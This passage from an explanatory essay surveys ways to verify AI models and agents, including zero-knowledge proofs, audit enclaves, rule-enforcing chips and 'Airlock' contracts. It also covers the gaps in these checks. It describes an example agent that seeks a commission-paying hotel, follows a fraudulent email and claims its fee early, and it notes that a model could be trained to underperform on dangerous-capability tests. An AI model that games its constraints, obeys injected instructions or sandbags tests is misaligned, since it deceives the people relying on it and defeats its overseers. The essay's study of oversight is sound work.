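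With the provider's cooperation, a zero-knowledge proof can show that an answer came from the sealed weights without revealing them. The main obstacle is time. *DiFR* (2025) reports that one system took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. A language model makes one pass for every token it writes, so at that rate, proving an answer of 2,000 tokens would take more than 18 days.

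*NanoZK* (2026) uses a separate proof for each layer of the model. The proofs for a 12-layer model total about 83 kilobytes, and a monitor with a limited budget can concentrate on the layers where a change would matter most. The method hides the weights from the monitor, but the provider can still read the user's prompt. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes another approach, which works with software that providers already use. The paper argues that the proofs add negligible overhead to serving billions of answers a day.

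A provider can also save money by proving only a random sample of answers. It would seal a record of every answer, and a lottery would pick the ones to prove. If an unaudited model wrote 10 per cent of the answers, 30 checks would have about a 96 per cent chance of exposing it. If it wrote one answer in 1,000, that chance would fall to about 3 per cent, and the monitor would need about 3,000 checks to raise it to 95 per cent. Sampling therefore works well against a provider that substitutes a cheaper model, but it would probably miss one that removes a safeguard for a few selected customers.

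These proofs cover how a model is used, not how the developer trained it, which is much harder to prove. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) cites an earlier method that took about 15 minutes per training step for a small image-recognition model. The paper's own method leaves out the calculations that update the weights, so the computation it needs doesn't grow with the number of steps.

Enclaves are a faster alternative. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which the developer sends its model to an enclave and the auditor sends the test questions and scoring program, all encrypted. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score with a signed statement that identifies the model and the test. Neither side sees the other's files, so the developer can't train its model on the questions.

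The developer later serves users by loading the model into another enclave, which runs it only if its fingerprint matches that of the audited model. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the model and its audit score. A user who receives a harmful answer could show the statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

Schnabl and colleagues tested the design with Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta. The enclaves ran on ordinary processors, so the researchers had to compress the model to run it there. The GPU, the type of chip normally used for AI, ran the uncompressed version.

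| | Processor with enclave | Processor without enclave | GPU without enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct answers on a knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Running the work in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as running it on the GPU, mostly because ordinary processors are slow at this work. Schnabl and colleagues expect a finished system on GPUs with built-in enclaves to cost perhaps five times as much as normal. Schlegel and Sun cite a result for Nvidia's Hopper chips, whose enclaves reduced performance by no more than 7 per cent. In 2025, however, such an enclave could not span several GPUs, and the largest models need more than one.

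The compressed model answered fewer questions correctly than the full model, so a safety audit of a compressed model might miss a dangerous ability that the full model has.

Everyone also has to trust the enclave's manufacturer. The parties could run the same audit on several manufacturers' enclaves, so that each user could rely on the one they trusted. But each enclave would then hold the model and the questions, and a flaw in any one of them could leak both.

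### Chips that enforce a promise

Enclaves can confirm which program ran. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose chips that could also block forbidden programs. They prepared the proposal for ARIA, a British government research agency, mainly with international agreements in mind.

Each AI chip would sit in a sealed case with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which could see all the data and instructions that went in or out. If anyone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the AI chip. The design would be open, so rival countries could check it for hidden weaknesses.

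The guarantee processors would issue signed receipts for the work their chips did. A developer could combine these to prove, for example, that it had trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing power, without giving the exact amount. It could also prove that it had not done something, such as a secret training run on those chips, if the receipts accounted for all of their capacity. They might show that a data centre used 70 per cent of its capacity to answer customers and 10 per cent for scientific simulations, and that the rest was idle.

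Owners could also bind their chips to a set of rules for a fixed period. During that time, not even the owner could remove the rules, and the chips could prove to others that the rules were in force. If each owner's commitment were due for renewal three months before it expired, the others would have three months' warning before any owner left.

Chip owners cannot easily make the commitments built into their chips conditional on a rival's, so one of them still has to go first. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the owners take turns binding a few chips at a time. If two companies had 10,000 chips each and bound 1,000 per turn, a company whose rival stopped would have at most 1,000 more chips bound than the rival.

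Outside authorities could impose rules similarly. The chips might have to install an update every three months or stop working, and changing the rules might require signatures from several governments. A developer could block a signal to shut down its chips, but it could not forge a new licence when the old one expired. This power could be abused, so Petrie and colleagues consider guaranteeing that some harmless uses always remain possible.

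They also estimate that countries would keep to such an agreement if breaking it gave a country at most a 75 per cent chance of winning the race for AI dominance, an uncontrolled race had at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and winning was no more than about 1.5 times as good as keeping the balance of power. A rough calculation that treats losing the race as worth nothing gives a similar result, with breaking the agreement worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01, and keeping it worth 1. The agreement therefore depends on detecting violations quickly enough to limit the violator's chance of winning.

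Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the technology is feasible, but expect very secure devices to take several years to develop. Early versions could use existing enclaves along with ordinary locks, seals and cameras, but inspectors would still have to visit. Countries that make their own chips could gradually leave the agreement by producing chips without the device. Developers could also train several smaller models separately and combine them into a system that exceeds the limit.

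### Contracts that an AI agent cannot break

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies a similar idea to the actions of AI agents. Two parties write their agreement in a formal language, and the agent works inside a program called the Airlock. Before the agent can use a tool, for example to make a payment, it has to supply a mathematical proof that doing so will not break the agreement. The Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof is wrong.

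The agent has to find a proof, which can be difficult, but checking the proof is easy. Unlike in a program equilibrium, neither party has to read the other's code. The agent also doesn't need a fixed plan. If the contract sets a total budget, the agent can divide the money as it likes, as long as it proves that each payment stays within the budget.

In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The agent can spend at most €2,000, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10 by an AI model that both sides chose beforehand. The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's €300 fee.

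In the example session, a misbehaving agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the Airlock rejects the booking because the hotel has no rating. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same answer, because the Airlock records the first one. It then books a hotel with a rating of 8 for €900. Later, a fraudulent email tells it to send the passport to an unknown address, and the Airlock blocks this too. When the agent claims its fee before the visa has arrived, the Airlock refuses. Once the agent proves that the trip is booked and the visa granted, the Airlock pays the fee without asking the family. If the deadline had passed first, the Airlock would have returned the money.

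The Airlock checks only whether each action keeps to the contract, so it does not need to recognise the commission or the fraud. This also limits what it can prevent. If two hotels both had a rating of 8, the agent could still choose the worse one because it paid a commission.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract holds at every moment, however the agent behaves, and they have published the code and machine-checked proofs. The guarantee assumes that the proof checker and the Airlock's software work correctly and that the descriptions of what each tool does are accurate. If a booking tool could add a charge that its description leaves out, the agent could exceed its budget despite a correct proof. The parties use remote attestation to check that the right software is running, so they also depend on the hardware.

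The framework is still at version 0.1, and the paper covers one agent working under one contract. In principle, an Airlock could also control a developer's releases. It would hold the key for putting a model on the public servers and use it only after receiving proof that the required tests had run and the scores met the agreed limits. This would put the release system from the first section, which gave both players a payoff of 0, into practice. The arrangement would work only if the developer had no other way to release the model, such as a second copy of the weights on servers the Airlock does not control.

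### Whether the rule is the right one

A proof establishes only the precise statement being proved. Canetti and colleagues observe that many possible uses of zero-knowledge proofs fail because nobody can say exactly what the proof should show. Auctions are an exception because economists broadly agree on which properties matter, but there is no such agreement on what makes an AI model safe.

A developer could prove that it deployed the audited model, that it ran every required test and that the model passed, but the model could still be dangerous if the tests were poor. If the tests caught 80 per cent of dangerous models, flawless verification would ensure that no developer skipped them or changed the results, but one dangerous model in five would still pass. A developer might also train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Petrie and colleagues think their chips might be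 able to show that this had not happened, but say it would be very hard to do while keeping the training private.

Some harms also depend on facts that no chip can observe. An AI system that searches a program for security flaws does the same calculations whether its user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. A monitor would need other evidence to tell the difference, such as who the user is and what happened afterwards.

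A badly chosen rule does more harm when these devices make it hard to change. Anthropic did not find that some of its thresholds were ambiguous until it had begun using them, but it could then rewrite its policy. A company that had locked the same thresholds into its chips for five years would have to keep them for the full term, even if they blocked harmless models and let dangerous ones through. A shorter term would let it correct the mistake sooner, but would also give it more opportunities to drop a rule that worked.
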